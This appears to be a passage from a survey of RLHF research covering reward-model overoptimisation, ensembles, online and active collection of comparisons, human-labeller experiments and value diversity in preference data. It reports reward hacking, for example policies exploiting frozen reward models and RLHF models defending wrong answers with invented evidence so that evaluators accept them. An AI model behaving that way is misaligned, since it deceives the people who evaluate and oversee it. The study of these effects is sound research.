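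| Rule | A | D, if the models disagree | D, if they all overrate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| Lowest score | 2.8 | −1.0 | 9.0 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 3.0 | −9.0 | 9.8 |

When the models disagree, the mean still favours D because two of them overrate it so badly, but the two conservative rules favour A. When all five models make the same mistake, every rule favours D.

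The experiments used open models and followed the design of Gao and colleagues. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some experiments the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. Most of the proxies had 44 million parameters. The five proxies in each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same data. They differed only in the starting values of the last layer and the order of the data.

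In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles improved the final gold reward over the average single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The conservative rules for combining the ensemble's scores showed no overoptimisation, but taking the mean led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

With PPO, the conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it and barely lowered the gold reward. With a single proxy, eliminating it took a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the gold reward considerably. With noisy labels, the spread of the five proxies' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised their mean, so training was moving towards responses on which the proxies disagreed. The spread grew by only about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule, which may explain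 why the conservative rules helped.

### Errors that all the models share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that real reward models make the same mistakes. They trained their reward models on human annotations and used larger models in place of people only for evaluation.

The researchers pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, producing 25 reward models per size and task. These 25 were about equally accurate on held-out data. For summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed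 more than half the time.

The Bradley-Terry model leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary, so it can differ between reward models and from prompt to prompt. If one model's scores for a prompt are all 10 points too low, the lowest score always comes from that model and the other four have no influence. To make the scores comparable before combining them, the researchers added a small training penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each comparison close to zero.

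Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked best. With the largest reward models and the mean of their scores, the summaries these ensembles selected in best-of-n sampling were better than the starting policy's 90% of the time, according to a larger T5 judge. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models. The rule for combining scores made little difference.

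Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further and led to more overoptimisation. The T5 judge's scores fell in many runs, though rarely with separately pretrained ensembles. That judge was trained on the same data as the reward models, and PaLM 2, a language model that wasn't, detected more overoptimisation.

Ensembles also failed to prevent several specific distortions:

- About 8% of the answers in the assistant dataset contained lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did.
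- Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original text.
- Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary is harder to contradict.

Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well when the choice between two options is close, but to underestimate it far from the training data. For example, people slightly preferred longer summaries, and five networks can all extrapolate that preference, and so agree, on a summary twice as long as any in the training data.

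These results are less encouraging than those with the gold model, even though the gold-model experiments used the less varied kind of ensemble. Part of the reason may be that the gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores, so those experiments couldn't detect errors it shared with the proxies.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much averaging can help. If J reward models each have an error variance of σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the error variance of their mean is

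σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

With σ at 1 and ρ at 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6 and a hundred reduce it to 0.505, while two independent models would reduce it to 0.5.

For best-of-n with light-tailed errors, the expected loss compared with the best of the n responses is provably at most 2 × √(2v × log n), where v is the variance of the error in the ensemble's mean reward. In an ensemble of five, lowering the correlation ρ between members' errors from 0.5 to 0 would reduce this bound by 42%.

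They also prove that disagreement can't reveal an error that all the models share. Suppose every model gives D a score of 10. If its gold reward is 10, the models are right, but if it is −3, they are all 13 too high. The scores are the same either way, so no calculation from them can detect the error. Detecting it requires a judgement from outside the ensemble.

A larger model makes that judgement imperfectly. If its errors are independent of the ensemble's, they look like errors that every reward model shares. For example, if the larger model overrates a response by 2 points and the reward models score it correctly, they will all appear to be 2 points too low. Afrin and Shihab's solution is to measure the errors against two outside judges and keep only the part common to both measurements. This works if the judges' own errors are independent, which is more plausible for a language model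 and a program that checks answers than for two similar language models. If a judge shares the ensemble's errors, as the T5 judge probably did, comparing the ensemble with it won't reveal them.

### Other measures of uncertainty

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues that a reward model should output a distribution of rewards for each response, which developers can then reduce to a single effective reward. One way is to assume that an adversary can make the distribution worse but incurs a penalty of τ per nat of KL divergence. If the reward is normally distributed with mean m and variance s², the effective reward is m − s²/(2τ). This is the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2τ), so λ can be read as a measure of how wrong the developer thinks the distribution might be. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also builds uncertainty into policy optimisation,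 and estimates it from an ensemble or by prompting a language model.

Ensembles need a lot of compute because every member has to score every response. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews versions that need less. Some put several output layers on one shared network, some train small adapters for each member, and others average the weights of several reward models into one. One comparison found that adapters prevented overoptimisation better than separate output layers did. Members that share more of a network may also make more of the same errors.

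*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises distance from familiar responses instead of disagreement. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of features h. If the error in the weights has a mean square of at most B over the reference policy's responses, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the error on any response to

√B × √(hᵀΣ⁻¹h)

where Σ describes how the features vary under the reference policy. The method subtracts a penalty based on the second factor, which it measures from a reference point.

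Suppose length is the only feature, and the reference policy's summaries average 30 words with a standard deviation of 5. A 60-word summary is six standard deviations above that average and a 35-word summary is one, so the 60-word summary gets six times the penalty. It gets this penalty even if every reward model scores it highly. The disadvantage is that an excellent answer gets the same penalty if the reference policy rarely produces anything like it.

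### Collecting comparisons in rounds

A more direct way to find shared errors is to have the labeller compare the optimised policy's own responses. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds, using the same 7-billion-parameter gold model as the ensemble experiments. In each round, the gold model compared pairs of the current policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new 70- or 160-million-parameter reward model and used PPO to optimise a 410-million-parameter policy against it. They repeated nearly every setup with eight random seeds.

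| Decision | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | The latest round, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything | Everything worked best |
| Which reward models to use | The latest, the mean or lowest score across rounds, or averaged weights | Little difference with the smaller reward models |
| Where the policy starts each round | The reference policy, the latest policy, or a mixture | The reference policy was most reliable |

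With one round of comparisons, the gold reward fell sharply and dropped below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the reference policy. After four rounds, policies that restarted from the reference policy kept a positive gold reward even at those distances. Keeping all past comparisons gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

Some of that advantage comes from having more data, because the fourth-round reward model was trained on four times as much as the first-round model. But reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 instructions also did much better than those from the first round. The number of labels was the same, so the improvement probably came from comparing more relevant responses. This supports the theoretical argument that coverage matters as well as the number of comparisons.

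Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained. The average proxy and gold rewards moved closer together with each round, but the differences between their full distributions still grew as the policy moved far from the reference policy. Averages can hide errors on a small number of very highly scored responses.

For reward models with 70 million parameters, combining models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one. With 160 million parameters, taking the mean or the lowest of the models' scores gave the largest improvement, and by the fourth round both methods nearly matched a single reward model trained on all the comparisons. These ensembles differ from the earlier ones because each member learned from a different policy's responses.

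Starting each round from the latest policy avoids repeating earlier training, but policies that had overoptimised recovered poorly even when the reward model improved. In these runs, the average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety, since a policy that gives nearly the same response every time leaves reinforcement learning with few alternatives to reinforce. The mixture, which averages the parameters of the latest policy with those of its starting point, improved steadily, but its worst runs did not recover.

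The results suggest that it is better for developers to keep old comparisons and restart from the reference policy, at least for models this small. However, restarting limits how far repeated training can improve the policy.

### Thompson sampling and epistemic neural networks

Wolf and colleagues used passive exploration. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) tested whether choosing which responses to show the labeller would reduce the number of labels needed. For each prompt, Google's small Gemini Nano model sampled 100 responses, and a selection rule picked two to show to a simulated labeller built on the larger Gemini Pro.

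The selection rules used an epistemic neural network, a reward model with an extra input called an index. Each index value gives a different plausible reward function. Here the index selected one of ten small networks, or heads, which all took the same language model's internal representation of the response as input. Differences between the heads' scores represent epistemic uncertainty.

The most effective rule was double Thompson sampling. It picks a head at random and takes the response that head scores highest. It then draws more heads until one scores a different response highest, and shows the labeller both responses. If seven of the ten heads rank A first and the other three rank E first, the labeller will almost always compare A with E. A response that no head ranks first will hardly ever appear.

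Passive exploration took 30,000 comparisons to reach a level that double Thompson sampling reached with about a tenth as many. Another rule chose the pair whose predicted outcome varied most between heads, to approximate information gain. It learned quickly at first but later fell far behind. The researchers suggest that it kept choosing comparisons that don't help to identify the best response.

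Gleave and Irving had reported in 2022 that choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement was no better than choosing them at random. Eisenstein and colleagues note that Gleave and Irving suspected their ensemble members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model. The Gemini experiment succeeded even though its ten heads also shared a pretrained model, so sharing one doesn't always prevent an improvement.

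The language model never changed in that experiment. The researchers measured performance by using the reward model to pick the best of 100 responses from Gemini Nano, so answers Nano rarely produces would be unlikely to be among the choices.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) removed this limit in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* with SEA, a method that updates the policy after each batch of comparisons and samples the next responses from the new policy. They tested it on summarisation, with policies of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model as the labeller. SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many comparisons as passive exploration that collected comparisons online in the same way. A version with a fixed policy stopped improving once its reward model had converged.

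The same experiments are an independent test of XPO, the optimistic version of DPO. XPO was slightly better than passive exploration for the smallest policy but not for the larger ones.

The best selection rule depended on who the labellers were. If they are users who want a good answer, double Thompson sampling works well because it shows them two promising responses. For paid labellers, where only the final policy matters, SEA did better when it picked the first response by Thompson sampling and paired it with the response whose comparison with the first was most uncertain. DPO adjusts the policy less when it learns from two responses of similar quality.

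### Efficient Exploration at Scale

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) combined online collection with active exploration in a larger experiment at Google DeepMind. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the 200,000 training prompts covered subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics. The simulated labeller was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices. Its labels were noisy because it drew each choice at random, using the Bradley-Terry formula to turn its scores into probabilities.

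Training repeats the following steps:

1. The policy samples 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, which gives 120 possible pairs per prompt.
2. For every pair, 100 heads each predict the probability that the labeller will choose the first response.
3. The labeller compares the pair for which these predictions vary most.
4. The 64 choices update the main reward model and then each of the heads.
5. The main reward model provides the signal for a small update to the policy, which then samples the next responses.

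Each head adds the outputs of two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns from the comparisons. The fixed networks help keep the heads' predictions different where there is little data. All 100 heads share the main reward model's network, so together they add less than 5% to its size.

In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. Predictions varied least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a choice between those would teach the reward model almost nothing. They varied most for "positive" and "Neutral."

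Sampling 16 responses also makes a rare answer more likely to be available. If the policy gives E once in 1,000 samples, E has a 1.6% chance of appearing among 16 responses, compared with 0.2% for two. The heads must still disagree about how E compares with another response.

The policy update in step 5 uses the probability p that a response would beat the other one in its pair, according to the main reward model. The strength of the update is

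p − ½ + ε

where ε is a small positive number that the paper calls an "affirmative nudge". Suppose p is 0.6 for one response and 0.4 for the other. Without ε, training pushes the first up by 0.1 and the second down by 0.1. If ε is 0.02, the pushes become 0.12 up and 0.08 down.

Without the nudge, online training improved the policy for a while and then made it much worse. A lower learning rate delayed the collapse, and going back to an earlier version of the policy avoided it, but both gave worse results than the nudge. The paper doesn't establish why the nudge works, but it may counteract the likelihood displacement seen in DPO.

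The policy also learns from pairs that the labeller never sees. For each labelled prompt, the algorithm adds the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards, and it trains on 64 further prompts without labels. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its recent versions. Because that average also changes, the policy can gradually move far from where it started.

### Tenfold measured, a thousandfold projected

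The researchers measured the win rate over the starting policy on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their algorithm matched the win rate that offline collection reached with 200,000, a measured tenfold reduction.

The paper also projects a saving of 1,000 times, with a million choices matching a billion collected offline. This comes from fitting a curve to each method's win rate w after n choices:

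w(n) = 1 − ½ × (n/a)^(−b)

where a and b are constants. If b is larger for active exploration than for offline collection, its advantage keeps growing. For the saving to rise from 10-fold at 20,000 choices to 1,000-fold at a million, b has to be about 2.2 times as large. If it were only 1.8 times as large, the saving at a million would be about 230-fold.

The projection also extends the offline curve from 200,000 choices to a billion, 5,000 times the largest number measured. The formula assumes that both win rates approach 100%. The saving will be smaller than projected if active exploration levels off below that, and could be larger if offline collection does, because offline collection might then never catch up, however many choices were collected.

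The paper says that online collection and active exploration each contributed large gains, but it shows their separate contributions only as curves, without numbers. The comparison between them is fairly clean because the policy samples 16 responses in both cases, and the main difference is whether the labeller sees a random pair or the pair with the most varied predictions. Moving from offline to online collection involves more changes, including new responses, continual updates to both models and the nudge. The closest separate estimate for active exploration is SEA's twofold to fivefold saving over passive online collection, though it comes from smaller models and a single task.

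Offline collection is also a weak baseline for commercial developers, who already gather comparisons in batches. Asghari and colleagues tested a method closer to this, training a new reward model and policy after every 25,600 choices. It did much better than offline collection, so developers who work in batches should expect to save less than the headline figure.

The same simulator labelled the comparisons and judged the final policies, so an algorithm that learned the simulator's mistakes faster would also have a higher win rate. An independent judge could have detected some of these mistakes. Other researchers can test the same ideas but can't repeat this experiment, because the prompts came from an internal collection and the paper says it isn't meant to give enough detail to reproduce the results.

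## Experiments with human labellers

Human labels are expensive, so even researchers who collected them often used simulated labels for their controlled comparisons. Some well-known results about "human feedback" come from these simulations, which appear in the same papers as the human experiments.

### Game-playing agents and simulated robots

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained policies to play seven Atari games and to control eight simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the clip that better fitted a short description of the task. The games have scores and the robot tasks have reward functions, so the researchers had a gold reward that didn't depend on the contractors. They could also replace the contractors with a program that always chose the clip with the higher reward.

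For the robots, 700 human comparisons were usually only slightly less useful than 700 simulated ones. In the Atari games, 5,500 human comparisons often did about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. The researchers suggested that human comparisons were less useful because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another, or worked in bursts that concentrated their labels on a small part of the game. Human comparisons sometimes worked better than simulated ones. In a driving game, for example, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, which gave the policy something to learn from before it could overtake. Each human experiment ran only once, while the simulated ones ran three or five times.

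The same paper is often cited for the claim that collecting all comparisons before training is dangerous. When the reward model learned only from early comparisons, a policy playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. That test used simulated labels, as did the test where choosing pairs by disagreement made some results worse.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and trained new policies against them from scratch. In three of the nine games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the new policies found behaviour that raised the predicted reward while the game score collapsed. The researchers saw no lasting exploitation when labelling continued during training, because the labeller could reject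 the behaviour as soon as it became common. The reward models had apparently learned from simulated labels, since the researchers chose the best of several runs and had only one run for each human setup.

Their human labels had a different problem. The researchers told contractors to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but the contractors favoured clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in particular directions. The policies learned to repeat those moves without making progress. With up to 6,800 labels per game, policies trained on human labels did clearly worse than those trained on simulated labels in three games, better in one and about the same in most of the others. Unlike random mistakes, a consistent habit like this doesn't average out as labels accumulate.

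### Overoptimisation as people rate it

Stiennon and colleagues showed in 2020 that human ratings can rise and then fall as optimisation increases, as the gold reward does in simulations. They trained summarisation policies against one reward model with a range of KL penalties, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with further optimisation labellers liked them less, even though the reward model predicted they would like them more. For the most heavily optimised policies, the predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices.

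This is direct evidence that overoptimisation isn't an artefact of gold models. But it comes from one task and a few policies, so we can't use it to test the formulas researchers later fitted to simulated curves, or to work out how the peak moves with the number of comparisons.

Human ratings are also an imperfect gold reward. The feedback-trained summaries were longer than the alternatives, and length explained about a third of the larger, 6.7-billion-parameter policy's advantage over a policy trained only on examples. After the researchers corrected for length, labellers still preferred the larger policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

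Asking people to rate a policy throughout training is expensive. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used a cheaper check. They split their human comparisons into two halves, fitted a reward model to each, then trained a policy against one model and monitored it with the other. The two scores rose together at first and then diverged, with the second model giving the lower score. Larger reward models were more robust.

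Comparing the two models' scores can't reveal an error that both models share, and ensembles have the same limitation. The same crowdworkers supplied both halves of the data, so the models can share errors, and the gap between their scores measures only part of the overoptimisation.

### Fresh comparisons for language models

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues compared offline and online collection of human labels on two style tasks. The policy had to continue a passage of fiction, positively in one task and with vivid description in the other. With 5,000 labels, the two methods did about equally well. Labellers split 50–50 between the online and offline policies' positive continuations, and preferred the online policy's descriptive ones 52% of the time. Quadrupling the number of offline labels also made little difference.

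Summarisation was harder. With 60,000 labels, evaluators preferred the online policy's summary on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.) Each percentage comes from 1,024 texts, so its standard error is about 1.5 points. That error reflects only the choice of texts, and two training runs with identical settings can also produce quite different policies. On Reddit, for example, the online policy with 60,000 labels lost to the one with 30,000 on 60% of posts. Since doubling the labels can appear to do that much harm, a 64% to 36% advantage is only moderate evidence that online collection is better.

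Bai and colleagues ran a better-controlled test. In roughly weekly rounds, they collected comparisons of responses from their latest policies, added these to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. Each round also added data, so to separate the two effects they trained two reward models on the same number of comparisons, about 44,000 each. One was trained only on comparisons of early responses, and the other on an even mixture of those and comparisons of responses already optimised against earlier reward models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. Since the number of labels was the same, the improvement must have come mainly from which responses people compared, as it probably did in Wolf and colleagues' simulation of repeated rounds.

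These rounds are a compromise between offline collection and the continuous collection that Ziegler and colleagues tried. Continuous collection needed answers quickly, which left little time to check them. By the time the labelling company identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that worker's choices. The company also mixed in test questions with known answers, built from the original model's responses. As the policy changed, these questions began to look different from the real ones, so workers could in principle tell when they were being tested. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that batches were the better method, and Stiennon and colleagues adopted them the next year.

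### The summariser that learned to copy

The 2019 summarisation policies mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Evaluators still preferred their summaries to human-written ones on 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. They slightly preferred a copy of the text's first three sentences to the policies' summaries.

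The instructions told labellers to penalise false statements but didn't mention copying. A copied sentence is usually true, and labellers can recognise one much faster than they can check a paraphrase. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers relied on this shortcut. Copying did make the policy's summaries more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset themselves, they found 26 and 29 accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only on written examples.

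The agreement rates are weak evidence that the labellers shared a habit. The paper's appendix reports the following rates for a choice among four summaries, where guessing would give 25%.

| Who chose the same response | Positive style | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |
| Two labellers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeller | 44% | 38% |

When comparing summaries, labellers agreed with one another more often than with the researchers, which is consistent with their applying a rule of their own. If they were only less careful than the researchers and made independent mistakes, they would agree with a researcher at least as often as with one another, as they did when judging style. The evidence is weak because the researcher–labeller figures have a margin of error of 5 points and the main text reports different values for them.

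Stiennon and colleagues responded by working more closely with their labellers, giving them detailed instructions, answering questions in a shared chat room and sending regular feedback. The labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. The team also used larger models and a dataset on which copying works badly, and started from a policy already trained on written summaries. In the 2019 experiments, starting from such a policy had alone cut whole-sentence copying to 6% on Reddit and 30% on news. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from better labels.

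The researchers' own labellers also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its human-written summary, and the researchers mostly agreed when they checked these judgements by hand. Some of the earlier labellers' apparent preference for copying may therefore have been a reasonable reaction to poor reference summaries.

### Answers that convince evaluators without being correct

Measuring how often labellers agree with researchers doesn't reveal mistakes that both groups would make. To find those mistakes, a study needs questions whose answers can be checked without relying on either group's judgment.

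In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave human evaluators between 3 and 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long passages were correct. RLHF training made the model better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the passage questions and 18.3 for the programming problems.

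The trained model defended wrong answers about the passages with selective or invented evidence. Its programs became harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed all the tests that evaluators wrote for them. The researchers hadn't trained the model to deceive anyone. If correct answers are hard to find and evaluators can't easily recognise wrong ones, a model can earn a higher reward by making its wrong answers more convincing. The evaluators worked under time limits and might have caught more errors with longer to check.

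More labels of the same kind would not solve this problem. Suppose that 60% of labellers prefer D, the confident recommendation of a useless spray, to A, the good answer about tomato leaves. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the estimated reward gap approaches log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points in favour of D. Its standard error is about 0.20 with 100 labels and 0.02 with 10,000. More labels make the estimate more precise, but it still measures how convincing the answers are. If the reference policy gave A and D equally often, the optimal policy with β at 0.1 would give D 98% of the time.

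Most of the remedies tested in simulation don't help here either:

- A majority vote of 101 such labellers would choose D about 98% of the time.
- An ensemble of reward models would agree that D is better, because every member learned from the same choices.
- Online collection would produce more comparisons that include D, and D would win most of them.
- Active selection would stop asking about the pair once its estimated gap was precise.

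Labellers need to know more when they choose. They could have more time, or a way to look up claims or run programs. If only 30% of labellers still preferred D after looking up the spray, the estimated gap would approach −0.85, and 100 labels would almost always be enough to get the sign right.

Ziegler and colleagues also suggested asking labellers to describe what is wrong with a summary or propose a correction, instead of choosing the better summary. Two labellers who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that both faults exist, which would make careless work easier to detect. The team didn't test the idea, and it still depends on someone noticing the fault.

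### Active against random selection

Simulations suggest that choosing comparisons well can reduce the number of labels needed several-fold, but the early evidence was less favourable. Ibarz and colleagues chose clips at random because they found that choosing them by an ensemble's uncertainty was no better and slowed down training. In 2022, Gleave and Irving also reported a negative result for language reward models.

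Researchers can use human labels to test how a method selects comparisons without hiring labellers. They take comparisons that people have already labelled, hide the labels, and reveal each one only when the method selects that comparison. This tests the choice among existing pairs, but not the choice of new responses from a changing policy.

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*. Their method favoured prompts that the reward model was uncertain about and that were unlike those already labelled, which avoided collecting labels for many nearly identical prompts. On two datasets of human preferences, it needed 33% to 68% fewer labels than random selection. They measured how well the reward model predicted people's choices, which the simulations showed to be an unreliable guide to the quality of a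 policy trained on that model.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, obtained a less encouraging result in simulated control tasks, such as making a robot run or twirl a pen. Their method, PreferenceEKF, works as follows:

1. It restricts changes in the reward model's weights to 200 directions, the subspace of the title.
2. It describes its uncertainty about the position in that subspace with a normal distribution.
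3. It draws 100 plausible reward models from the distribution and uses them to find the pair with the highest information gain.
4. After each answer, it updates the distribution with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements.

The researchers compared this way of representing uncertainty with four others, including an ensemble of five networks. Every method started with 8 labelled pairs and could select 60 more for labelling from a pool of 150,000. The researchers measured how quickly each method learned to predict held-out choices, averaged over 12 tasks.

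With simulated labels, active selection significantly outperformed random selection for three of the five methods, but not for PreferenceEKF (p = 0.077). The ensemble benefited most from active selection, but PreferenceEKF did better on average with random pairs than the ensemble did with actively selected ones. In these experiments, learning more from each label mattered at least as much as selecting which pairs to label.

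Zhou and Biyik then used crowd-sourced human labels from an earlier project. None of the five methods predicted the choices well, and active selection didn't beat random selection for any of them. The researchers think this is probably because the annotators had different preferences. PreferenceEKF assumes a single reward function with some uncertainty around it, which poorly describes two groups who want different things. The researchers didn't test this explanation, for example by collecting labels from one person at a time.

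Ordinary noise could have the same effect. Suppose each question has two equally likely answers and a labeller gives the right one with probability q. A label then carries at most 1 − H(q) bits of information, where H is the entropy function from the formula for information gain. However the questions are selected, 60 labels carry at most 32 bits at 90% accuracy and at most 4 bits at 65%. The simulated labels in the main experiments were wrong about 5 to 15% of the time. If the crowd's labels were wrong much more often, 60 may have been too few for any method to learn much.

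This makes the negative result hard to interpret. When random selection learns almost nothing, active selection has little to improve on, and the comparison might come out differently with 6,000 labels. The experiment also used small networks, with two layers of 64 units, and only five runs per task. The result is a reason not to assume that gains with simulated labels will carry over to crowdsourced ones, but it doesn't show that active selection fails with human labellers in general, and it is weak evidence about language models.

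### Which simulated findings have a human counterpart

| Finding from simulations | Evidence with human labels |
|---|---|
| Quality rises and then falls as optimisation increases | Yes, for summaries |
| Larger reward models allow more optimisation | Partial: in Anthropic's split-data test, a second reward model was the judge |
| More comparisons move the peak | No curve based on human ratings |
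| Comparing the latest policy's responses helps | Yes for an assistant with the number of labels held fixed, moderate for summaries, no effect on simple style tasks |
| Continued labelling stops game-playing policies from exploiting the reward model | Not tested separately with human labels |
| Active selection needs fewer labels | Mixed for predicting people's choices |
| Active selection trains a better language model with fewer labels | No direct test |

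The evidence from human labellers is therefore strongest that overoptimisation occurs and that fresh comparisons help. The evidence for the exact curves, and for the tenfold saving from combining online collection with active exploration, still comes from simulated labellers.

Some findings from experiments with human labellers have no counterpart in the usual simulations. Contractors tried to steer game-playing policies towards exploration, labellers may have used copying as a shortcut, and evaluators accepted wrong answers that came with convincing evidence.

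Testing the tenfold saving with human labellers would be expensive, mainly because the baseline needs 200,000 offline labels. A developer would have to pay people for those as well as the active labels, and then pay a separate group of evaluators, who would need enough time and information to judge the two policies.

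## Surveys: whose preferences the data can express

Even careful labellers can express a preference only if the responses they are shown differ in the relevant way. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their religious faith, and others would want a secular reply about giving themselves time to heal. If a developer samples four replies from the model and all four are secular, a religious labeller will choose one of them, perhaps the warmest, and the dataset will contain that choice but no sign that the labeller wanted something else.

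If the reward model is a weighted sum of features, every weight on religious content fits these choices equally well. Neither recruiting more labellers who are religious nor choosing pairs by the reward model's uncertainty would help, because there would still be no religious reply to put in a pair.

### A survey of people and models

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, surveyed people to find out how much their preferences vary, and tested whether models' responses vary as much. They used two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had identified as the main ones in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study:

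- Traditional values emphasise religion, family and authority, while secular-rational values emphasise reason and openness to social change.
- Survival values emphasise economic and physical security, while self-expression values emphasise individual autonomy, diversity and a say in decisions.

The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "What are some productivity hacks?", and chose among four short responses. Two represented opposite ends of a value dimension, one took a balanced position, and the fourth was the ordinary response of Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. About 70% of the prompts concerned the two dimensions above.

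Each choice was scored 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expression, 0.5 if it was balanced, and 0 if it was traditional or survival. A person's preference score on each dimension was the average of these values. In every country, the scores centred on the balanced position and spread widely in both directions. The distributions looked similar across countries, so tuning a model to each country's average would leave most of the disagreement in place.

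The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, and GPT-4o judged which side of the balanced response each answer fell on. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions. The models varied somewhat more in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some shifted towards traditional and survival values.

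The 41% figure describes where people's averages lie, not the share of people who would be happy with a model's answers. It also leaves out every choice of the ordinary Llama response, which people picked 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India. The researchers excluded these choices because the Llama response usually leaned secular-rational or self-expression, which gave people two options on that side and one on the other. Including them shifted the scores towards self-expression but left them balanced between traditional and secular-rational values.

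The exclusion leaves only about three choices per American on each dimension. If everyone had picked at random among the other three responses, their scores would also have centred on the balanced position, with a standard deviation of about 0.24. Some of the spread between people is therefore due to chance, and 41% is only a rough guide to their settled preferences.

The evidence about the models doesn't have this problem. When the researchers sampled four responses to a prompt independently, as developers usually do, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional response and 30% contained a survival one. Making the choice of words more random didn't reliably make the values more varied. These figures rely on the GPT-4o judge, which agreed with the researchers' own labels about 80 to 91% of the time.

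### Negatively correlated sampling

Negatively correlated sampling makes a response less likely to enter the candidate set if a similar one is already there. Zhang and colleagues did this by asking a model for all four responses at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and a second sentence that specified only the format. The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose from 30% to 53%, so the models could evidently write such responses but seldom did without the instruction. If four independent samples include a traditional response 15% of the time, reaching 60% would take at least 23 samples per prompt, far more than a labeller could reasonably compare.

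To see whether this helps training, the researchers used prompts from PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). They prepared three versions of the dataset, each with different candidate responses: four independent samples from Llama 3.3, the original responses from PRISM's 21 models, or four negatively correlated responses from Llama 3.3. A GPT-4o judge then simulated a labeller with one fixed value, always choosing, for example, the most traditional candidate. The researchers trained Llama models on these choices, and the same judge compared the trained models with the originals. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's win rates after supervised training on the chosen responses, followed by DPO.

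| Value the judge favoured | Independent samples, one model | Independent samples, 21 models | Negatively correlated, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

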